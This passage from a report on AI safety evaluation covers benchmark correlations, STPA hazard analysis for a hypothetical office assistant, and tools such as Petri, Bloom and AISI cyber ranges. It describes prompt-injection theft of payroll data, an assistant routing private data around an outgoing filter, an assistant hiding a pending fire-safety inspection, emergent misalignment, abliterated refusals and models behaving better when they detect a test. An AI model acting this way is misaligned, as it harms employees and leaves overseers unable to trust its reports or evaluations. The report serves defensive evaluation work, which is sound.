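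Correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark fails to measure safety. A more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, and a hospital that buys it benefits from that whatever the cause. The correlation is a much stronger objection when a developer credits its safety research for a higher score, because the score would probably have risen without that research. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't by itself show that a benchmark is good.

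Later work supports the warning for some kinds of benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models did worse. Accuracy on BBQ, the social-bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Other components of HELM Safety are saturated, which suggests that BBQ separates the top models. If so, part of that ranking may reflect reasoning ability.

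The overlap can also depend on the choice of metric. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between MMLU and the official F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The correlation between MMLU and specificity, the share of harmless records a model correctly labels safe, was only 0.16. F1 is also flawed here because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models.

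The correlations also depend on which models are included. Knowledge correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models, but at −0.16 across 40. The correlations from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current models. Publishers should recalculate the correlations for each component whenever they add a new generation.

### Looking for causes inside a model

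Scores on two benchmarks can rise and fall together across models because one mechanism drives both, or because developers who train hard against one risk also train hard against the other. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used factor analysis on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, and found one dominant factor across different types of harm. It concludes that models refuse mainly through a shared mechanism. The factor analysis can't establish that on its own, but the paper also cites research on models' internal activity, which found that a single direction in that activity controls refusal.

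Changing the model gives more direct evidence. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with "abliterated" versions, which have had the refusal direction removed, to check that their scoring tool responds to a known difference in safety. The tool separated the two versions almost perfectly in most configurations. They used only eight scenarios, too few to compare categories of risk, but a builder could run her whole scorecard on such a pair. If the biological-misuse and privacy scores both fell sharply while the deception score stayed the same, she would know that the first two depend on a common mechanism in that model, and that anyone who disabled it would defeat both protections.

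A less invasive method is to record which internal features a benchmark's prompts activate. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) used this to estimate how redundant each of 17 benchmarks was, and the estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy calculated from models' performance. These were capability benchmarks, and the 26 models compared were checkpoints that differed in training time and data mixture, so the result may not hold for safety benchmarks. Two prompts can also activate the same feature without that feature determining either answer.

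### When the parts need not agree

Whether low correlations between a scorecard's components indicate a fault depends on what kind of measure its builder intended. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, distinguishes two kinds. In a reflective measure, an underlying trait produces the indicators, as a patient's temperature produces the readings on three thermometers. The readings should agree, and if one doesn't, that thermometer is probably faulty. In a formative measure, the indicators make up the thing measured, which is their weighted score.

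Desai and colleagues give the Apgar score as an example of a composite whose parts need not correlate. Doctors use it to assess newborns on five signs, including heart rate and breathing. Nobody would drop breathing from the score because it correlated poorly with heart rate, since a baby needs both.

High correlations between indicators are reassuring in a reflective measure, but in a formative one they suggest double counting. Removing one of several good indicators does little harm to a reflective measure, whereas removing a component of a formative measure changes what the index means. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) therefore requires agreement between indicators only for reflective measures. The validity of a formative measure has to be shown through its relationship to something outside the index.

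Most composite safety scorecards are formative, even if their publishers don't use the word. The Center for AI Safety combined virology, deception and overconfidence because it decided that a safe model should do well on all of them, not because it had discovered a single trait behind them. Low correlations between the benchmarks don't undermine such an index. But people usually read a single benchmark as reflective, as when they take a HarmBench score to measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the evidence of several traits is a problem for that reading.

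A formative index is also a weaker guide to each of its components when they are weakly correlated. If six equally weighted and equally spread components correlated at 0.22 with one another, the composite would correlate at 0.59 with each component and explain only 35% of the variance in models' scores on that component.

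## Finding combinations of risks that separate tests miss

A company that gives Larch access to its staff records and a mailbox needs to know how often two failures will occur in the same task. It can't work this out from Larch's component scores or from correlations across models.

### What separate failure rates leave open

Suppose Larch answers 1,000 emails as a personnel assistant. In 100 of them, it follows an instruction from someone who has no authority to give it. In 50, it attaches a private file without checking who will receive it. Either mistake may be harmless alone, since the stranger may only want a table reformatted and the unchecked recipient may be the right one. But if Larch makes both mistakes on the same email, it can send the payroll file to a thief.

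The separate rates only set limits on how many emails cause both failures:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If the two failures occur at rates of 5% and 10%, they can occur together in anywhere from 0% to 5% of cases, or 0 to 50 of the 1,000 emails. The joint rate is 0.5%, or five emails, only if the failures are independent. With a correlation of just 0.2 across emails, it rises to about 18 emails. Some correlation seems likely, because one malicious email can cause both failures. Safety engineers allow for such dependence when they estimate risk, as Yu and colleagues point out, but a benchmark's pass rate contains no information about it.

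Even these limits hold only when both rates are measured on the same emails, but a scorecard's rates come from different prompts. Larch might mishandle private data in 5% of chat questions about home addresses but in 60% of emails from supposed auditors, so the joint rate for those emails could be far above 5%. Without data from the new task, the joint rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the benchmark rates are.

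Assuming that failures are independent is most dangerous when estimating how well several safeguards work together. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, 0.1% of attacks get past all three if the safeguards fail independently, but up to 10% do if they miss the same attacks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for removing the smoke, but the malfunction also cut that system's power. An email filter that uses the same language model as Larch could similarly fail when Larch does, because the same disguise could work on both.

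### Long chains of steps

An assistant's task may take dozens of steps, such as opening a message, finding a record and writing a reply. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all 32 steps of a task succeed is 0.95³², or about 19%. The same 95% average is compatible with very different results:

| How the failures are spread | Runs in which all 32 steps succeed |
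|---|---|
| Independently | 19% |
| Half the tasks are easy (99% per step) and half are hard (91%) | 39% |
| All in the same 5% of runs | 95% |
| One or two in every run | 0% |

More runs finish without a failure when failures cluster in a few hard tasks than when they are spread evenly. Readers therefore can't tell from a 95% success rate per step alone whether the assistant completes nearly all of its runs without a failure or none of them.

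The 95% may not hold across the chain either. An evaluator who tests steps separately gives each one a clean input, but in a real task each step works on the previous step's output. Leveson and Thomas note that any analysis that breaks a system into parts assumes, among other things, that the parts behave the same alone as they do together. On the other hand, an assistant that notices and corrects its mistakes can finish safely even when a step fails, so the share of tasks that end safely isn't necessarily 19%.

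### When every part passes

Joint rates measure how often two components fail together, but a system can also fail when none of its components does. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until tow trucks arrived, even though the device, the cars and the ferry had all worked as intended.

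*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents that can't reach a forbidden capability alone may reach it together, if it requires something from each. The proof is deliberately simple. It shows only that checking agents separately can't guarantee they are safe together, and it doesn't estimate how often the combination is unsafe.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often two "skills" that pass a safety check separately create a risk together. Skills are add-ons that give an agent abilities such as reading files or using the network. Of 1,520 skills collected from a public registry, 651 contained none of ten forbidden combinations of abilities. Software flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills because the two together completed a forbidden combination. After a human reviewer checked a sample of 200, the team estimated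 that only about 18% of the flagged combinations were real risks, which is about 4% of all pairs under a further assumption.

The team also tested whether models would act on the risk, and found that this depended mostly on the model. When asked directly to carry out a harmful action, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted it in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control that changed only the installed skills, compliance was highest with no skills installed. A dangerous combination of abilities therefore justifies testing a system but doesn't show that it will fail the test.

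### How fixing one risk can change another

Researchers can also look for dependence by altering a model and measuring how its other properties change. An early example is *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model towards answers people prefer. The team applied RLHF to four small models, using about 100,000 pairs of better and worse answers from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested each model before and after.

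| Property | Average relative change after RLHF |
|---|---|
| Recognizing immoral actions | 31% better |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher |
| Accuracy on questions about popular falsehoods | 25% lower |
| Leaking private information | 12% higher |
| Toxicity | No clear change |

The results in the first two rows may have the same cause. In the ethics test, the model had to say whether an action was against human morality, and the right answer was always yes. In the bias test, it had to say whether it agreed with a stereotype, and the right answer was never yes. A model that had become more inclined to say yes would therefore look both more ethical and more biased. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suspect that sycophancy explains the rise in bias. That would still be a real side effect, but different from the model becoming prejudiced. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and developers'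 methods have changed since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, changed models by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs. They applied five steering methods to three small models, aiming to suppress refusals, reduce made-up claims or reduce bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Their summary of side effects is:

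entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)² over the untargeted datasets)

Squaring removes the sign, so improvements and deteriorations count equally, and readers have to check the separate results to see which occurred. Scores for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, fell most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusals also lowered scores on everyday moral judgments by up to 26%. Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2%. Suppressing refusals made Llama 3.1 8B much more willing to agree with toxic statements but had a negligible effect on Qwen 2.5 7B. One method reduced made-up claims in the Llama model and also improved some social behaviours.

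The refusal experiments removed a safeguard, so they don't show what happens when a developer strengthens one. *The Missing Half* (2026) includes a test closer to that case. Training two Qwen3 models to refuse harmful requests also strongly reduced their risky behaviour in scenarios about a model's own training, but the same method barely reduced it in Llama 3.1 8B.

Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were harmful, but only 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance were. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers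 presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as its content.

That paper also found a shared cause of misaligned answers on many topics inside one Qwen model. Blocking a pattern of internal activity during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding the pattern to an untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

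Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured changes in eight kinds of bad behaviour. To compare behaviours with different starting rates, they divided each increase by the room left for it:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise in deception from 60% to 77% is thus a shift of 0.425. Gemma 4 31B's deception shifted by that much on average, but its average shift across all eight behaviours was only 0.079, which hides the change in deception.

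Single misalignment scores also hide differences between individual behaviours. Scores on the standard eight-question test correlated strongly with the overall size of the change in behaviour (rank correlation 0.84). But 68% of pairs of trained models with identical scores on the test differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, despite a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

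Domingues and colleagues also found that Qwen3.8 27B barely changed on any behaviour, with its misalignment rate going from 13.5% to 13.7%. The model may be unusually robust, or the training method may not have reached enough of it, since the method altered the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. The team trained each model only once per dataset, so repeating the training could give somewhat different figures.

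Reducing one risk can also reduce another as a side effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to about 41%. The training also lowered the model's honesty score on MASK, one of the tests in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, from 56% to 46%. Steering the retrained model towards honesty raised its MASK score to between 75% and 79% and roughly halved its rate of misaligned answers.

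Given these experiments, evaluators can't safely assume that a fix to one component leaves the others unchanged, but the results don't support a general rule about whether the others will improve or worsen. If the developer trains Larch to deceive less, the evaluator should rerun the whole scorecard, including the components that seem unrelated. A full rerun will catch many side effects, but not interaction gaps such as the payroll failure.

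### Choosing combinations by hazard analysis

To find interaction gaps, the evaluator has to decide which conditions to put together. Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries have a method for this called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. It looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out four steps:

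1. Define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Model the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how those unsafe actions could come about.

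In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) notes that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but don't describe a systematic way to find hazards. He suggests using STPA to check what model evaluations cover. This needn't take very much work. In a Google pilot on service reliability, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The STPA handbook claims that the method finds everything older methods find and more, but the people who wrote it also developed and teach the method, and few people have tried it on AI systems.

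Suppose a small company makes Larch its office assistant. Larch can read and send email, open and edit shared files, and pay invoices up to $2,000 without approval. A filter scans outgoing attachments for personal data. The office manager gives Larch its instructions and approves larger payments.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests listing everyone the system affects, asking what each person values, and turning each value into a loss. Employees value privacy, so one loss is private information reaching someone with no right to it. For the owner, a loss is money going to the wrong account. Suppliers and new employees need Larch to do its job, so the list should also include unpaid bills and contracts that never arrive. Without these, the analysis would favour an assistant that refused everything.

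In the intended control structure, only the manager commands Larch, but anyone who knows its address can send it text that it may treat as an instruction. The feedback also has gaps. The manager sees only payments above $2,000, and the filter checks attachments but not the text of messages.

**Unsafe control actions.** Mylius describes four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and the evaluator applies each of them to each thing Larch can do:

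| | Sending a file | Paying an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Not done when needed | A new employee never gets her contract | The electricity bill goes unpaid |
| Done when it causes a hazard | A stranger gets the payroll file | A fraudster's account gets the money |
| Done at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The file goes out before anyone confirms the recipient | The payment goes out before the goods arrive |
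| Stopped too soon or continued too long | An auditor's link to the files still works after the audit | A subscription payment continues after cancellation |

The evaluator then writes loss scenarios, which describe how each entry could happen. In the scenario for a payment to a fraudster's account, someone posing as a regular supplier writes that its bank details have changed. Larch updates the supplier's record, as it would for any address change. Three weeks later, a genuine invoice for $1,800 arrives. Larch checks it against the record, finds the supplier and the goods correct, and pays the account on file. The amount is below the limit, so nobody reviews it. A test of how Larch handles suspicious payment requests would miss this, because the payment request is genuine.

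In another scenario, the filter blocks a legitimate attachment, an impatient employee asks Larch to find another way, and Larch pastes the private data into the message text, which the filter doesn't check. The filter makes this failure more likely by giving Larch a reason to bypass it.

A combination of actions can cause harm even when nobody is malicious. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar assistant that moves a work meeting because it clashes with the user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The assistant then emails the user's coworkers about the change and tells them the reason. Reading a calendar, moving a meeting and sending a notice are each harmless alone.

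The evaluator can now rank the combinations by how bad the loss would be and how little has to happen to cause it:

| Combination | Loss | What has to happen | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email, private files, outgoing email | Everyone's pay records | One convincing message | High |
| Stranger's email, editable supplier records, payments without review | Repeated theft | A message, then a genuine invoice | High |
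| Calendar details, outgoing email | One person's medical secret | Ordinary rescheduling | High |
| Blocked attachment, impatient employee | One person's records | A false alarm from the filter | Medium |
| Cancelled subscription, recurring payment | A small sum | A missed message | Low |

Broad severity bands are enough, since numerical scores would suggest a precision that nobody has. A combination that could cause an intolerable loss should stay on the list even if it seems unlikely. The combination of outside content and the ability to act deserves particular attention. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Anthropic showing that this pairing makes prompt injection more damaging.

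The method depends on analysts knowing how the system actually works. Their own tools may need the same analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to software that uses a language model to carry out STPA. One hazard it found was that the software could email a report with unresolved errors.

### Too many combinations to test

No one can test every combination of settings, but relatively few tests can cover every pair of values. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes a device with 20 settings that can each take 10 values, which gives 10²⁰ possible configurations. These contain only 19,000 different pairs of values, and each test covers 190 of them because it sets all 20 values at once. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 100 tests, and one tool did it in 180.

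Testing pairs of conditions is worthwhile because most software faults seem to need only a few conditions to trigger them. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of settings could have revealed 97% of the flaws. In reports on a web browser and server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Nobody has shown that language-model agents follow the same pattern.

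A small example shows what a pairwise design can miss. Larch's personnel job has three conditions with two values each, which makes eight combinations. Four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Sender | Files Larch can read | Larch can email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee | Public | Staff only |
| 2 | Employee | Private | Anyone |
| 3 | Stranger | Public | Anyone |
| 4 | Stranger | Private | Staff only |

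None of these tests combines a stranger, private files and the ability to email anyone, which are the three conditions behind the payroll failure. An evaluator who relied only on the pairwise design would report full coverage but miss the most important failure. Hazard analysis identifies the missing combination, which she can add as a fifth test.

Coverage also depends on how the evaluator defines the conditions, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out in a study of systems that answer questions about images. If the only values for "sender" are employee and stranger, a set of tests can cover every pair of values without including a stranger who poses as an auditor. *M$^3$-Test* therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes rather than the share of inputs it covers.

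The order of events is a bigger problem. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and an assistant that reads, remembers and acts depends heavily on them. The supplier fraud, for example, works only if the false bank details arrive before the genuine invoice. A table of settings doesn't record that order, so the evaluator has to write out the sequence by hand.

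Language models also give different answers on different runs, so one run per combination isn't enough. If Larch fails 10% of the time under some combination, the evaluator needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating 180 tests 22 times takes nearly 4,000 runs, which may be practical for short automated tasks but not for a week in a simulated office.

A sensible plan is to search broadly with a pairwise design made up of short tasks, and save the long, realistic tests for combinations that hazard analysis ranks high. The broad search can find pairs that nobody thought of, and the ranking ensures that the worst known combinations get enough runs even if the pairwise design doesn't cover them.

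The company can also remove some combinations from the list by changing the system. Doshi and colleagues propose rules outside the model that block certain flows of data, such as private calendar details going into an email. In a formal model of their calendar assistant, the rules prevented the leak while still letting the assistant reschedule meetings. They haven't yet shown this in a working product, and the rules depend on correct labels for what is private. But if Larch can't send private files outside the company, the evaluator only has to check that the block works, which takes far fewer tests than estimating how many strangers could talk Larch into sending them.

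## Designing and running an integrated evaluation

Once an evaluator has chosen which conditions to combine, she has to build a setting where they can meet and run the whole system in it. The work has six steps:

1. Fix the system under test and its permissions.
2. Write the scenario.
3. Decide what counts as a failure.
4. Run repeated trials.
5. Read the transcripts.
6. Score the runs and check the judge.

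In this example, Larch is again the office assistant, with a mailbox, shared files and a small spending limit. The evaluator wants to know whether a stranger can get the payroll file from it.

### Fixing the system and writing the scenario

She first writes down everything that could change the result: the exact version of Larch, the company's instructions, the tools and permissions, the outgoing filter, and how much text Larch may process before a run ends. She needs the exact version because versions with the same name can perform differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack twice as often as an earlier version with the same name.

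Larch should have the permissions it will have at work. With fewer, it may be unable to make the mistake she is looking for, and with more, it may make mistakes that the real system couldn't.

The scenario sets out Larch's job, the contents of the mailbox and files, and what other people will do. The evaluator adds legitimate work alongside the stranger's message so that an assistant that ignored all its mail wouldn't pass. A new employee is waiting for her contract, and a real accountant has a question.

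Simulated tools should work like the real ones, because errors caused by a mismatch are not evidence about safety. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated GitHub search tool that lacked some of the site's usual search syntax, which agents often used anyway.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A run can end in more than two ways, so the evaluator lists the possible outcomes before she starts:

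| What Larch does | Data protected? | Job done? | Record as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the auditor's identity with the manager, sends the contract | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Refuses to answer any outside mail | Yes | No | Over-refusal |
| Attaches the payroll file to a draft, then stops to ask | Yes, so far | Partly | Partial failure |
| Sends the payroll file | No | Perhaps | Failure |
| Crashes before opening the message | Unknown | No | No result |

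Some cases are open to argument. Seah and colleagues report an exercise in which testers had to consider whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. An evaluator who settles such questions after seeing the results can push a model's score up or down, even without meaning to.

In that exercise, an agent failed if it carried out part of a harmful task or refused a harmless one. For one type of task, it also failed if it couldn't operate its tools. Agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, so part of the low pass rate may reflect incompetence. Keeping the rows of the table separate avoids confusing incompetence with the other kinds of failure.

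### How many runs are enough

Suppose Larch protects the payroll file in all of 50 runs. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record over n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | True failure rate could still be |
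|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An assistant that leaks nothing in 50 runs could still have a true leak rate of about 6%. At that rate, it would leak the file about once a month if it received 20 such messages a month.

The limit also applies only to the scenario as written. Fifty runs with one email show how Larch responds to that email, but a real thief would write a different one. Running ten versions of the email five times each tests Larch against more variety, although runs that share a version aren't fully independent.

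Far fewer runs are enough to estimate an average reliably. Gautam and colleagues, whose audit tool scores models from 0 to 100, found that a single run of an ordinary model typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points, while the average of nine runs was within 0.9 points. The second figure slightly overstates the method's reliability, because the nine runs are part of the ten. In a cybersecurity strand of the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Single attempts were unreliable there. On about half of the tasks in the easier of two benchmarks, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

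An evaluator who stops after ten runs because the average has settled has learned very little about failures that happen once in a hundred runs. When even one failure would be intolerable, evaluators should base the number of runs on how rare a failure they need to detect.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records messages, tool calls and what the tools returned. The evaluator should read the transcripts of every failure and a random sample of the passes, because a model can pass for the wrong reason. Seah and colleagues found agents that copied a planted instruction as ordinary text without treating it as a command. Those agents did no harm, but they may not have recognized the danger, and they might have followed the instruction if it had been written more naturally.

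Transcripts also show when things went wrong. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 170 unsafe runs and marked the first unsafe decision in each. In 55% of the runs, that decision came within the model's first two turns. The main cause was poor reasoning about what the model had authority to do in 48 runs, and giving way to pressure in 40. A developer would fix these differently, perhaps with a hard limit on permissions for the first and more training for the second.

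### Automated auditing with Petri and Bloom

The cheapest way to hold many long conversations with a model is to have another model conduct them. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this, in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI has used Petri to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as independent of any developer.

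In Petri, an auditor model runs a conversation with the model under test, called the target, and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor starts from a seed, which is a short description of a situation, such as a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. It invents the user, writes the target's instructions, simulates any tools, and can go back to an earlier point and try another approach. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 seeds and describes conversations of up to 30 turns. Its judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, including sycophancy and how aware the target is of being tested.

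Petri is meant for finding problems. Bloom, a companion tool, measures how common a known problem is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. One model studies a description of the behaviour and any examples.
2. It writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. It plays the user and the tools in each scenario.
4. A judge scores the transcripts from 1 to 10.

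The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The team tested 16 models for four behaviours, including committing sabotage when instructed to and favouring themselves in decisions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour.

To check that Bloom responds to real differences, the team instructed models to show ten quirks and compared them with the same models without those instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one. The current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, runs on Petri's framework, has 20 built-in behaviours and also scores each scenario's realism.

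For Larch, the evaluator could use Petri to look for unexpected ways of mishandling staff data, then use Bloom to estimate how often the worst of them occurs.

### Executable scenarios

Petri's auditor makes up the environment as it goes. In an executable scenario, software tracks the files, permissions and tools, so the evaluator can see what the agent changed as well as what it wrote.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE*, from research institutes in Beijing, has 1,072 scenarios in 16 subcategories of risk. For each subcategory, human experts wrote seven scenarios and a language model proposed 100 more, which Jia and colleagues filtered down to 60. In each scenario, a simulated user presses the agent for up to four turns. The team ran 12 models through every scenario twice, once with instructions that stressed trust and once with instructions that stressed caution, for a total of 25,728 runs.

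In one scenario, a building-permit assistant receives a summary stating that a building has passed all its inspections. The assistant looks up the records, which show that a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. It reports no problem anyway and finalizes the permit when the user mentions a deadline. Someone who read only its last message might blame the bad summary, but the tool log shows that the assistant had already retrieved the record that contradicted the summary.

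On average, 47.1% of runs were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were below 10%, and Llama 3.3 70B was above 80%. Models with fewer unsafe runs also tended to make more progress on their tasks (rank correlation −0.85 between the unsafe rate and task completion), so caution hadn't made the safer models useless. GPT-5.4 helped write the scenarios, played the user and was the main judge, so its blind spots could affect every stage. Three other judge models gave broadly similar verdicts, but that checks only the judging.

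The joint exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes took a more manual approach. Its fraud and data-leakage strand adapted existing benchmarks, gave agents simulated tools, and translated 156 tasks from English into eight languages. Some tasks were harmful requests, some were harmless requests with a hostile instruction hidden in the material, and some were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, such as sending a document to someone who shares a name with another person. Both people and two judge models marked the runs.

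The larger agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller 23%, with one run per task. Seah and colleagues note that a two-point difference within one language is about three tasks. They intended the exercise more to improve testing methods than to rate models.

### Long simulated tasks

AISI's longest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps from reconnaissance to control of a corporate network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

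Evaluators can report cyber range results as the average number of steps a model completed or as how often it finished. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps over ten attempts and finished three times. The seven unfinished attempts must have averaged just under 18 steps. A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average but would never have taken over the network.

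The average number of steps completed is still useful, because it can rise long before any model finishes. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), AISI found that the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best single run by any model in that comparison reached step 22, so a count of completions would have stayed at zero over the whole period.

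By May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* earlier reported 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5, and the change to 3 could easily be due to chance. The apparent doubling for Mythos Preview would also be weak evidence of improvement on its own, but the first completions of the second range make a real improvement more likely.

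These ranges measure what a model can do when told to attack, whereas Petri mostly tests what a model tends to do. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and AISI gave the models initial access, so good results on the ranges don't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI plans to add active defences.

### Testing with people

A simulated user behaves the way a language model predicts users will behave. NIST's ARIA pilot combined model testing, which used fixed prompts, with red teaming and field testing, which both used real people.

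Larch's evaluator would learn something different from each level. Fixed prompts show whether Larch follows the company's rule about staff records. Red teaming shows how much effort it takes to make Larch break the rule. A week of use by employees shows how often they make requests that could lead Larch to break it, which the evaluator can't estimate from the other two levels.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a human uplift study, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. The odds of writing a feasible virology protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used frontier models as for a group that had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would imply that about 54% of the group with models did. The study needs a comparison group because some people would have succeeded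 without a model.

In red teaming, the effort needed to get past a system's safeguards can be a better measure than pass or fail. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, so all of them would fail a pass-or-fail test. But for certain kinds of malicious request, the effort experts needed differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

People are slow and expensive to recruit, and they learn from the first attempt, so the evaluator can't run the same person through the same scenario fifty times. She also can't let a real thief contact real staff. A field test of Larch would need an actor and invented records, which would remove some of the realism that justified the test's expense.

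### What the runs cost

| Design | Size of one evaluation | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | 170+ conversations of up to 30 turns | Fees for three models, over a few hours |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 2,144 runs per model, up to four turns each | Building and checking scenarios and tools |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Ten attempts, up to 100 million tokens each | Building the network, then very long runs |
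| Testing with people | Limited by recruitment | Testers' time and supervision |

Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, roughly estimated that each complete run of the 32-step range by Mythos Preview costs $2,900 to $3,500, assuming three or four attempts per success. That implies about $900 to $1,000 an attempt. Ten attempts would cost around $10,000, and the 300 needed to lower the upper limit on the rate of an unseen failure to 1% would cost about $300,000. Prices change quickly, but long tests will probably remain too expensive to repeat hundreds of times for every model.

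### When a model recognizes the test

A model that notices it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves better as a result will look safer than it is. Seah and colleagues saw evaluation awareness at least seven times in English. One agent complied with a request to invent an identity for an official application, but described the task as an exercise and warned against misuse in real life.

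In *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic rewrote seeds to remove implausible details and added a classifier that sends the auditor's unrealistic messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. This figure includes only cases where a model wrote that it suspected a test, so the remaining awareness could be higher than measured.

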